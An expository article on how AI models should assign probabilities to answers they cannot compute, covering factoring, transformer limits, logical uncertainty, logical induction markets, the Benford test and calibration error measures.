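# Calibration and truthfulness in AI systems on questions too hard for them to compute

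## Which questions have an answer that a model cannot work out?

Roughly, an AI system is calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right, and truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. Both standards are easiest to apply when a question asks for a fact the system either has or lacks, such as a capital city or a stranger's birthday. They are harder to apply when arithmetic or logic determines the answer and textbooks give a procedure for finding it, but the system cannot carry out the procedure. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text.

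In the example used throughout, an evaluator (a person who tests a model) picks two prime numbers in secret, multiplies them, shows the model only the product, and asks for the last digit of the smaller prime. If the product is 3233, anyone can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn until they reach 53, which divides it exactly. The answer is therefore 3. If the primes have about 308 digits each, the question is worded the same way and the same procedure would still give the right digit, but no computer could finish it.

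### Determinable questions and their neighbours

We call a question determinable if it has a fixed answer that a known finite procedure would find, given enough time and memory. The procedure needs no information from outside the question. For example, we can find the factors of 3233 by division alone. A model can fail in much the same way on four other kinds of question, and the evaluator's story includes examples of three.

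A question about someone's birthday has a fixed answer, but a model cannot work it out by reasoning. Without looking it up, the model can know the date only if its training text contained it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat birthdays as arbitrary facts, which have no pattern from which a learner could infer them. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Thinking for longer would not have helped the model, though a search engine might have.

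"Will the evaluator publish the two primes next year?" concerns a future event, and no known procedure computes the answer from anything available today. "Is 3233 a large number?" is vague. Someone could know everything about 3233 and still have no answer, because nobody has defined how big a number must be to count as large.

Undecidable problems are the ones people most often confuse with hard ones. A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm can solve every instance of it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives the standard example, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually halts. Many individual cases are still easy. If a program stops after ten steps, running it shows that it halts. Undecidability is therefore a property of a whole family of questions, some of which may still be determinable. Factoring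 is decidable, since trial division works on every whole number above 1.

A question's category can depend on the model's training data. If the evaluator's primes had leaked onto a web page before training, a model might have memorised them and answered by recall instead of arithmetic, so the evaluator has to keep them secret.

### How an answer gets out of reach

A determinable question is out of reach for a model when the model cannot answer it within a given budget. The budget limits the time, memory, and tools the model can use, and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it can write while reasoning.

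For some questions, nobody has a feasible method of finding the answer. Complexity theory studies what is feasible by examining how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the input. Stenseke introduces it with a salad bar of 30 ingredients. Judging each ingredient separately and taking the good ones requires 30 judgments. Finding the best combination by imagining every possible salad requires considering 2<sup>30</sup> − 1, or 1,073,741,823, salads, which takes 34 years at one per second. The number of judgments grows polynomially, meaning that it stays under some fixed power of the number of ingredients, while the number of salads grows exponentially, doubling with each new ingredient. Faster hardware helps surprisingly little with exponential growth. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years (Stenseke mistakenly prints 37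 billion years). Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise.

Trial division takes time exponential in the length of the evaluator's number, since each further digit in the product roughly triples the divisions needed in the worst case. Mathematicians have much better methods, but no published method would let an ordinary computer factor a product of two random 308-digit primes. Kalai and colleagues list computational hardness among the causes of model errors, with the decryption of a coded message as their example, and they point out that even a superhuman AI could not break the laws of complexity theory. That is true, but the hardness of factoring and of breaking most practical encryption is only conjectured, because nobody has proved that fast methods do not exist.

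In other cases the model can follow a method that would give the answer, but it runs out of tokens before it finishes. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models multiplication problems in October 2026, most of them with a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. GLM-5.3, a model with publicly available weights, got 2 of 20 products of 20-digit numbers right and hit the limit before finishing the other 18. With a higher limit, it would presumably have got some of those right.

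A model's form can also prevent it from working out an answer. Kalai and colleagues use the example of the trigram model, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. When it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", its input is only "out of" in both cases. It therefore errs at least half the time on this pair, however much text it has trained on.

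Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers each time they produce a token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about their limits. Without written intermediate steps, and under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth does not grow with the input. It follows, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025), that such a model probably cannot tell directly whether a path connects two given points in a graph. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives another example, tracking the order of five objects through a long series of reshuffles. Both results rest on standard conjectures that certain complexity classes differ. They also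 concern idealised networks on inputs of unlimited length, so they do not show that a particular model must fail on a particular short input.

Finally, a model may have the capacity to represent a solution but never learn it. Long multiplication is the best-studied example, and it also shows how much whether a model can solve a problem depends on its compute budget.

### One multiplication, three budgets

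A small transformer can fail to learn to multiply two four-digit numbers when it must answer without writing out any steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained one in the ordinary way, on problems and answers. It got fewer than 1% right, and enlarging it from 2 layers to 12 did not help. They then trained a two-layer network on examples that at first included the written-out steps, and removed more of the steps at each stage of training until only the problem and the answer remained. That network got 100% right, so a two-layer network is large enough to represent the solution, but ordinary training fails to find it. The ordinary network quickly learned the first digits and the last digit of the product but never learned most of the middle ones, which depend on many partial products and carries at once.

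The outcome can depend on details that look trivial. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a model with 4.8 million parameters reached 89% on the same task when the training text had a space between digits, and 1% when it did not.

Large commercial models show a similar gap when they answer with little or no working. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight of them on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. On multiplication, every model that did not reason at length scored 60% or less, where the score is roughly the share of leading digits correct before the first error. Written reasoning raised the scores considerably but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues forbade calculators but could not verify that the closed models did not use them,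 so they treat these results as an upper bound.

This fits the theory. Schoolbook multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> products of single digits, 16 for four-digit numbers and 400 for 20-digit ones, and a model that writes out its steps can record them. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that an idealised transformer that may write a number of steps polynomial in the length of its input can solve exactly the polynomial-time problems. By late 2026 the strongest models could do such multiplications in practice, at least at moderate lengths. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each got all 120 products right, up to 20 digits by 20. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, got 5 of the 20 longest right, and its 15 failures were all finished replies with a wrong number. For a user that is worse than GLM-5.3 running out of room, because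 nothing in the reply marks the answer as wrong.

With a calculator, the difficulty mostly disappears. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on addition and found that all of them lost accuracy as the numbers grew longer, except Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. The same should hold for multiplication, since a calculator multiplies as exactly as it adds, provided that the model copies the numbers in correctly. An answer found this way still counts as one the model can work out, because tools are part of the budget. A question about the product of two 20-digit numbers can therefore be out of reach for a model that must answer at once but within reach for the same model with a scratchpad or a calculator.

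### The example at full size

Now suppose the evaluator multiplies two random 1,024-bit primes to get a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 decimal digits. This takes about 95,000 single-digit products, which a patient person could do with pencil and paper in several days. Recovering the primes from the product by trial division would take more than 10<sup>300</sup> divisions. No feasible method is known for a non-quantum computer, even with a scratchpad or calculator. The evaluator knows the answer because they chose the primes.

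A model can still rule out some last digits for the smaller prime. A large prime cannot end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, since 2 would divide it, or in 5, since 5 would. That leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9, and large primes are divided almost equally among these four endings. The last digit of the product does not narrow the choice further. If the product ends in 3, the smaller and larger primes end in 1 and 3, 3 and 1, 7 and 9, or 9 and 7. Each possible ending for the smaller prime pairs with exactly one for the larger, and the same holds when the product ends in 1, 7 or 9. So a model that cannot factor the number should give each of the four digits a probability of about 25%.

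### What confidence is about

That 25% is a credence, the probability a reasoner assigns to a statement, here "the smaller prime ends in 7". Confidence can also attach to an answer already given. If the model has replied "7", its confidence that the reply is correct should also be 25%, but if it has replied "1, 3, 7 or 9", it should be practically certain. A success forecast is a model's estimate, before it starts, of how likely it is to solve the problem. This forecast can be very different from the credence. A model that divides reliably and has just received 3233 may have a credence of only about 25% in "the smaller prime ends in 3" but a success forecast close to 100%, because it can still work out the factors. With the 2,048-bit number, the forecast is 25% because the model can only guess the last digit, and it would be practically zero if the evaluator asked for the whole prime.

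Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty means asserting only what one believes, so the term applies to a model only if it has something like beliefs. Suppose the smaller prime ends in 3 and a model answers "7". The answer is untruthful regardless of how the model reached it. It is also dishonest if the model gave 7 only a 25% chance of being correct, but it may be honest if a mistaken calculation had left the model sure of 7. If the model instead guesses "3" and doesn't say it is guessing, the answer is truthful but not honest.

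Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". A model can always abstain, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gave this reply to everything would make no mistakes. The reply "It ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9" differs from abstention because it tells the evaluator something true, though not what was asked.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Philip Dawid, give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if a model gives 25% to "the smaller prime ends in 7" for a thousand of the evaluator's numbers, about 250 of those primes should end in 7. For any single number, though, the last digit of the smaller prime is already fixed, so it is not obvious what justifies a probability other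 than 0 or 1.

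## What probability should a reasoner give to a fact it cannot compute?

The usual axioms of probability allow only 0 or 1 as the answer. They assign probability 1 to anything that could not have been false, and they make every statement at least as probable as anything that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a remote digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in arithmetic any statement implies a true one. A reasoner who obeys the axioms must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, a model that gives 25% to "the smaller prime ends in 7" is making a mistake, even though it cannot find out whether it should have said 0 or 1.

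This result assumes that the reasoner is certain of every logical and mathematical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Real reasoners have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what they already know but that they have not computed. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty by imagining a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input was set by a coin toss they did not see, and thinking will not tell them how the coin landed. They may also know the input but be unsure of the output because they have not worked out what the program does with it, in which case thinking would help.

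A reasoner could treat the prime's last digit like the roll of a four-sided die and give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of 25% each. But three of these outcomes are arithmetically impossible, and the probability axioms don't settle which impossibilities a reasoner may treat as open. The reasoner also has to keep track of how its guesses are related. If it has noticed that one prime ends in 7 exactly when the other ends in 9, it should give those two statements the same probability. If it has not noticed, it is unclear what it should do.

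The trouble extends to empirical science. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. They had learned only that the theory implied an old observation, something a logically omniscient reasoner would have known as soon as Einstein wrote the theory down. The philosopher Clark Glymour drew attention to such cases in 1980, and Daniel Garber, responding to him, named the difficulty the problem of old evidence.

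### Who could win the bet?

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the best-known argument for the axioms. They treated a credence as a price. Someone with a credence of 60% in rain will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the same person also has a credence of 60% in no rain, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and a person is open to one if and only if their credences break the axioms.

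Suppose that the smaller prime does end in 7. A reasoner with a credence of 25% will sell, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it ends in 7. The ticket is certain to pay, so the reasoner is certain to lose 75 cents. The bookmaker can offer this apparent Dutch book only by knowing which side of the bet wins, which requires either factoring the number or, like the evaluator, having chosen the primes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit this objection to the philosopher Ellery Eells. A bookmaker need only know one logical fact that the reasoner does not to run a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind.

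Losing to such a bookmaker seems no more irrational than losing to someone who has already seen the result of the race. A defender of the axioms can reply that the race might have gone the other way, whereas the prime had to end in 7. That difference is real, but it doesn't help the reasoner, who cannot tell which side of the bet had to win.

The betting argument still works when the bookmaker needs no special knowledge. Suppose a model gives 25% to each of 1, 3 and 7 as the last digit of a large prime, but 40% to 9. Anyone who knows that large primes must end in one of these digits can sell it a $1 ticket on each for a total of $1.15 and pay back only $1. Other errors show up only over many bets. A model that gives 30% to 7, 20% to 9 and 25% to each of the others cannot be made to lose for certain on any one prime, because its credences add up to 100%. But someone who sells it tickets on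 7 for a thousand different primes collects $300 and can expect to pay out about $250.

A similar argument uses accuracy instead of money. Suppose the error of a set of credences is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 or 0). With 25% on each digit, the error is 0.75<sup>2</sup> + 3 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.75 whichever digit is right. Certainty in the right digit has an error of 0, so 25% on each is worse if only one outcome is possible. But a reasoner who cannot rule out any of the four digits has to consider all four cases, and no other set of credences has a lower error in every case. Certainty in 7, for instance, has an error of 0 if the digit is 7 and an error of 2 if it is not.

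### Allowing for the cost of thinking

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the modern theory of personal probability, pointed out a difficulty with it. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking's reply from the same year, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, opens with this example.

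Suppose naming the digit correctly wins $1. A guess among the ten digits is worth 10 cents, so computing the answer is worthwhile only if it costs less than 90 cents. This sensible calculation uses a credence of 10% in each digit, which the axioms forbid. Someone who obeyed them would already be certain of the digit and would see no value in computing it, so the theory cannot describe the choice between computing and guessing. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would lead to paradox. One worry is a regress, since deciding how long to think about a bet also takes thought, which has its own cost.

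The statistician I. J. Good had been more hopeful. In 1950 he proposed a weaker form of coherence (agreement with the axioms) that a limited reasoner could satisfy. He later described dynamic probabilities, which change when the reasoner thinks for longer, without any new observation. His favourite example was chess, where the rules and the position fix whether White can force a win. A player who looks three moves ahead has only a probability, and looking a fourth move ahead may change it. Good also defined rationality of the second type as maximising expected benefit after deducting the time and effort of thinking. This doesn't stop the regress, though in practice people stop it by habit or rule of thumb.

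In the standard theory, a statement gets probability 1 if it is true in every logically possible case. Hacking replaces logical possibility with personal possibility, where something is possible for a person unless they know it to be false. A truth of arithmetic then has to get probability 1 only once the person knows it, and *A* can be more probable than *B* until the person knows that *A* implies *B*. This avoids logical omniscience only if people don't automatically know everything that follows from what they know. Hacking accepts that someone can know *A* and know that *A* implies *B* without knowing *B*, because they have never put the two together.

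This resolves the bookmaker problem. The bets that exploit a credence of 25% guarantee a loss in every logically possible case, but not in every case that is possible for the bettor. The bets on four tickets for $1.15 guarantee a loss in both sets of cases, if the bettor knows which digits large primes can end in.

Haim Gaifman took a related approach in his 2004 paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. His reasoner works with a limited set of sentences at a time. Its probabilities must respect the logical relations it can establish within that set, and it may have to revise those probabilities when it gains time or memory and the set grows. Coherence then comes in degrees that depend on resources, so a weak reasoner and a strong one can assign different probabilities to the same statement and both be reasoning well.

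These proposals permit 25%, but Hacking's also permits many other probabilities. A person who gives 97% to "the digit is 7" and 1% to each of the others, for no reason, breaks none of his rules. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues make the general objection that relaxing the axioms until someone has proved an implication doesn't settle what probability to give before the proof. They think a reasoner with no better information should match the rate at which similar claims are true, an idea they trace to Savage. Someone who is nearly sure, for no reason, that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is a 9 is reasoning badly even if the digit is a 9.

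### Should omniscience stay on as an ideal?

Some philosophers keep the probability axioms as an ideal and accept that nobody meets it. David Christensen (2004) points out that people cannot keep all their beliefs consistent either, yet few conclude that inconsistency is not a defect. An ideal can describe perfect reasoning without implying that people are to blame for falling short of it. Declan Smithies (2015) argues that a reasoner may lack evidence about whether it will rain, but everyone already has as much justification for a logical truth as anyone could have, because no fact about the world could count against it. On his view, the reasoner who gives 25% may be perfectly reasonable by ordinary standards and still fall short of ideal ones.

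It also fits how people talk about their own progress. A mathematician who has proved a theorem usually thinks that it was true all along and she has only now found out, not that it used to be 80% likely and is now certain.

Using the ideal to compare reasoners who all fall short of it causes a problem. Suppose one model gives 25% to each possible digit, while another gives 100% to 7 without any grounds. If the digit is 7, the second model's credences exactly match those of an omniscient reasoner. Ranking the models by closeness to the ideal would then place a lucky guess above a sensible estimate.

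Christensen himself found a deeper problem in 2007. Suppose a reasoner correctly proves a theorem, then gets strong but misleading evidence that a drug has damaged her ability to follow proofs. Logical omniscience requires her to stay certain, but respecting evidence about her own reliability seems to require some doubt. If both are parts of ideal rationality, even a reasoner who never makes a mistake cannot satisfy it in full. This matters for AI systems because they have plenty of evidence that their own calculations go wrong. Whether an unreachable ideal places any obligation on a reasoner is a separate question about whether "ought implies can".

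### Credences as prices in a market

Hacking and Eells had both suggested keeping the betting argument but weakening the bookmaker. Garrabrant and his co-authors, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up this suggestion. If the bookmaker has only limited computing power to find bets, a reasoner can be safe from the bookmaker without knowing everything. The result is logical induction, whose definition has four parts.

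Each sentence φ in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day *n* the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each share, written *P<sub>n</sub>*(φ), and will buy or sell at that price. The price is the reasoner's credence in φ, so a price of 25 cents is a credence of 25%. A market is the sequence of daily price lists, *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>, *P*<sub>3</sub> and so on.

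The setup also includes a slow theorem prover. By day *n* it has proved a finite set of sentences, *D<sub>n</sub>*, which only grows over time. It eventually proves everything that follows from the axioms of the chosen theory, but a given theorem may take an extremely long time to appear.

The bookmakers are computer programs called traders. On day *n*, a trader reads the prices and computes what to buy and sell. It must do this in time polynomial in *n*, a limit that does not apply to the reasoner.

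Nobody knows on day *n* what all the shares are worth, so we consider every value a trader's holdings could have that is consistent, in a basic logical sense, with the sentences proved so far. A trader beats, or "exploits", the market if these possible values rise without limit over time but never fall below some fixed floor, which means it risks a limited amount of money and stands to make an unlimited amount.

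Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This condition rules out only unlimited profits by efficient programs, whereas de Finetti's ruled out every Dutch book, including those that only a bookmaker with unlimited computing power could find. A trader that bought "the digit is 7" for 25 cents and made a lucky profit of 75 cents would not count as exploiting the market, because its profit is limited.

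In the two papers, Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these, that a program can compute the credences and that efficient bettors cannot exploit them. They then prove versions of the other ten. For example, long before a reasoner can run a program, it should realise that the program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, and give the two outcomes probabilities that sum to at most 1. It should not be certain of anything it can never prove. It should also expect its future credences to be better than its present ones.

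The proofs tend to work by assuming that the prices have a flaw and then describing a trader who would get rich from it. One example is the proof that the price of each sentence eventually settles down. If the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time. It could do this forever without risking more than a few dollars, so the prices of a logical inductor cannot keep swinging like that.

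### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by describing an algorithm that computes its prices. Its existence isn't obvious, because the reasoner has to resist infinitely many traders.

The reasoner's basic method is to choose prices at which the traders' orders cancel out. Suppose only two traders trade shares in a sentence. At price *p*, one wants to buy 10 × (0.7 − *p*) shares and the other wants to buy 30 × (0.3 − *p*), where a negative number means selling. Together they want 16 − 40*p* shares, which is zero when *p* is 0.40. At that price the first trader buys 3 shares, the second sells 3, and the reasoner has no net position on which to lose money.

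This fails if a trader's orders can jump suddenly as the price changes. For example, if a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above, its orders are never zero. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences at once. For some sentences, the orders don't cancel and the price goes to $0 or $1 instead. For example, if every trader wants to buy at any price, the price goes to $1, where a buyer cannot profit.

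The algorithm handles infinitely many traders by adding one each day from a list of all polynomial-time trading programs. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and scales back any trade that could lose more than the budget. It then combines the copies into one trading firm, using weights that shrink for later traders and for larger budgets, so that the firm's total possible loss is finite.

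On day *n* the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's new trades could gain at most 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars, however the open questions turn out. The firm's total gains are therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies inside the firm would make unlimited money, and even a tiny fixed share of that would eventually outweigh the other copies' limited losses. The firm would then make more than $1, which is impossible, so no trader exploits the market.

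### Patterns and frequencies

A logical inductor learns some facts well before the theorem prover reaches them. Take a program that runs for an enormously long time on each input *n* and then always prints an even number, and let φ<sub>*n*</sub> be the sentence "on input *n*, the program prints an even number". Every φ<sub>*n*</sub> is a theorem, because one could prove it by running the program, but the proofs may get longer far faster than the prover can produce them. The guarantee is that if a polynomial-time procedure can write down the sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, … and all of them are provable, then

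*P<sub>n</sub>*(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) → 1 as *n* → ∞.

For large *n*, the price of φ<sub>*n*</sub> is close to $1 on day *n* itself, not just later when the proof arrives. Suppose the price on day *n* fell below 95 cents again and again. A trader could buy a share on some of those days and wait. Each share would eventually pay $1, for a profit of at least 5 cents, and the trader could limit its risk by not buying more until the prover had settled its earlier purchases. This trader would exploit the market, so the price cannot keep falling below 95 cents. The same argument applies to any other figure under $1.

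Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorems faster than Hardy could check them. After enough of Ramanujan's claims turned out to be right, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before seeing a proof.

Many questions have no such pattern, and here the traders push the price towards a frequency. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if φ<sub>*i*</sub> is true and 0 if it is false. A trader who wants to beat the market must pick out some of the sentences to bet on, which one can describe by giving each sentence a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every way of choosing the weights in polynomial time (with a total that grows without limit),

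(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>*) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>*) → *p* as *n* → ∞.

Suppose the sentences are true with frequency *p*, and no efficient selection of them has a different frequency. If the theorem prover also eventually proves or disproves each one, the price a logical inductor gives the *n*th sentence on day *n*, *P<sub>n</sub>*(φ<sub>*n*</sub>), converges to *p*. The weights used to select sentences may depend on the market's own prices, so a trader cannot do better by betting only on days when the price looks wrong.

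The condition on weights is essential. If the sentences alternated between true and false, half of them would be true, but a trader could choose to bet on just the even-numbered ones. A logical inductor would learn to alternate its prices, and 50% would be a poor credence for any of the sentences.

This is where the 10% for a digit of π comes from, though it doesn't apply to the *n*th digit on day *n*. A polynomial-time trader has time to compute that digit by then, so the prices for it must end up close to 0 or 1. The 10<sup>*n*</sup>th digit is a better example, since nobody knows how to find it in a number of steps that is polynomial in *n*. If there is no efficient way to predict those digits, and each digit turns up a tenth of the time, the credence in "the 10<sup>*n*</sup>th digit is a 7" approaches 10%. Both assumptions seem very likely, but nobody has proved either.

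### The Benford test

A reasoner could get the right frequency for digits of π just by giving each possible digit equal probability. This method fails the Benford test, which Scott Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar and colleagues proposed in 2015. The test uses the leading digits of numbers too large to compute. It is named after Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1.

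A number begins with a 1 if it lies between a power of ten and twice that power. This happens when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log<sub>10</sub> 2, which is about 0.301. If the fractional parts for a set of numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 30.1% of the numbers begin with a 1. The digit *d* then comes first with frequency log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*), which is 17.6% for 2 and falls to 4.6% for 9.

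Powers of 2 are an easy check. For each number of digits, exactly one power of 2 begins with a 1: 1, 16, 128, 1,024 and so on. The first hundred powers, from 2<sup>0</sup> to 2<sup>99</sup>, have between 1 and 30 digits, so 30 of them begin with a 1.

The test uses numbers that grow much faster. The first is 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27. The second is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Each later number is far larger than the one before in the same way. The first two numbers begin with 2 and 7. Nobody knows the first digit of the third, although one could in principle find it by multiplication. To pass, a reasoner must give the statement "the *n*th number begins with a 1" a probability that approaches log<sub>10</sub> 2 as *n* grows.

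A reasoner fails if it gives 50% to every statement it can neither prove nor refute, or if it gives each leading digit 11.1% because there are nine possibilities. To find the correct figure, it must know something about how numbers of this kind behave, either from a general argument like the one about logarithms or from cases it can check.

Logical inductors pass if the leading digits in the sequence follow Benford's law and no efficient method can pick out cases where they don't. If the price stayed at 11.1 cents, a trader could keep buying shares and make about 19 cents on each, on average. At 50 cents, it could keep selling them and make about 20 cents on each. Only a price of 30.1 cents leaves no profit in either trade. But the trader can't collect until the theorem prover works out these digits, and for the third number alone that would take longer than the age of the universe by a margin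 that is hard even to write down.

### From the long run to a single question

Garrabrant and colleagues call their result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search and has to consider every combination of true and false for the open sentences. With 50 sentences, that is 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, or more than 10<sup>15</sup>. It also has no way to decide which questions to spend time on. A logical inductor therefore uses far more computing power than the traders it has to resist, which run in polynomial time.

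A more basic limit is that the guarantees concern the long run and barely constrain credences on any one day. *Logical Induction* proves that if you replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with any others, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader that profits for a million days and then stops has made only a finite amount. The criterion therefore allows a credence of 97% in "the digit is 7" today, but it rules out giving such miscalibrated credences forever, on question after question.

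Another reason the evaluator's numbers are an awkward fit is that the theorem about frequencies requires an efficient program that writes out the questions. If that program multiplied the two primes itself, a trader could run it too and get the answer.

A reasoner could apply long-run results to a single question by asking how often similar claims are true, but would have to decide which claims count as similar. The third number in the Benford test can be grouped with other quantities that have nine possible values or with other very large powers, and the two groupings give different answers. Over time, traders who use the better grouping make money from those who use the worse one, but a reasoner who has to answer today must choose a grouping without the traders' results.

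*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) offers another model of fair bets on unproved statements. It combines probability with the theory of algorithms and also assumes that traders have limited computing power. MacFie connects the model with a proposal by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who imagined future papers reporting that a conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999 and that proving it with certainty would cost $10 billion. MacFie argues that such "semi-rigorous" proofs would unavoidably involve some subjectivity. If that is right, two careful reasoners with the same budget could disagree about the probability of a theorem without either having made a mistake.

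*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, is about choices rather than beliefs. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, some of which may be bets on remote digits of π. Efficient programs recommend options and predict the reward for following them, and the agent has to keep testing each program and follow the ones whose predictions hold up. Such an agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payout, just as if the digit were random. Under this theory it is rational for Savage's bettor to guess, but the theory again describes only what happens eventually.

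*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, comes closer to addressing the single question. It starts from how mathematicians estimate things they cannot prove. They assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Near 10<sup>308</sup>, about one whole number in 709 is prime. If whether a number is prime were unrelated to whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime about once in 503,000 tries. But the two numbers are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate. They also both avoid being multiples of 3 less often than unrelated numbers would, which cuts it by a quarter. After similar corrections for all the other primes, the estimate is about one in 381,000.

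Each step gives a reason for a particular number before anyone has checked a case. Christiano and his co-authors asked for a general procedure that would revise its estimate as it received such arguments, without being misled by bad ones. They listed properties it should have, found that no existing candidate had all of them, and left open whether such a procedure exists. The 25% for the last digit of the smaller prime similarly presumes that nothing a model can feasibly compute from the product is related to that digit. A fast factoring method would overturn this presumption.

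## What does calibration demand when computing power is limited?

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, which is why it can apply to facts that are already fixed. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, give the standard definition. Let *x* be a statement drawn at random from some collection, *p*(*x*) the probability a forecaster gives it, and *y* its truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *v* it uses,

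E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v*.

The left-hand side is the share of true statements among those that received the probability *v*.

Calibrated forecasts are useful to someone who has no other information. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probabilities should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu show that someone who decides by the forecast alone should follow the same rule, treating the forecast as the true chance of rain, if the forecasts are calibrated, even if they are crude.

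### Reliability bins and ECE

A model may use so many different probabilities that few statements receive the same one. Evaluators therefore usually sort statements into bins by probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the fraction of its statements that turned out to be true. The table shows this comparison for an invented model that answered 1,000 questions and stated its confidence in each answer.

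| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 500 | 25% | 24% | 1 point |
| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 300 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 7 percentage points. Without bins, the formula is ECE = E|E[*y* | *p*(*x*)] − *p*(*x*)|.

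The measured calibration error can depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster that faces two equally common kinds of statement, one always false and the other always true. If it gives 50% to both, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gives 49.9% to the false ones and 50.1% to the true ones, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises to 49.9 points, although each forecast has moved by only 0.1 points. Using an odd number of equal-width bins puts both forecasts in the middle bin and brings the measured error back to zero, while an even number puts a boundary at 50% and leaves the error at 49.9 points.

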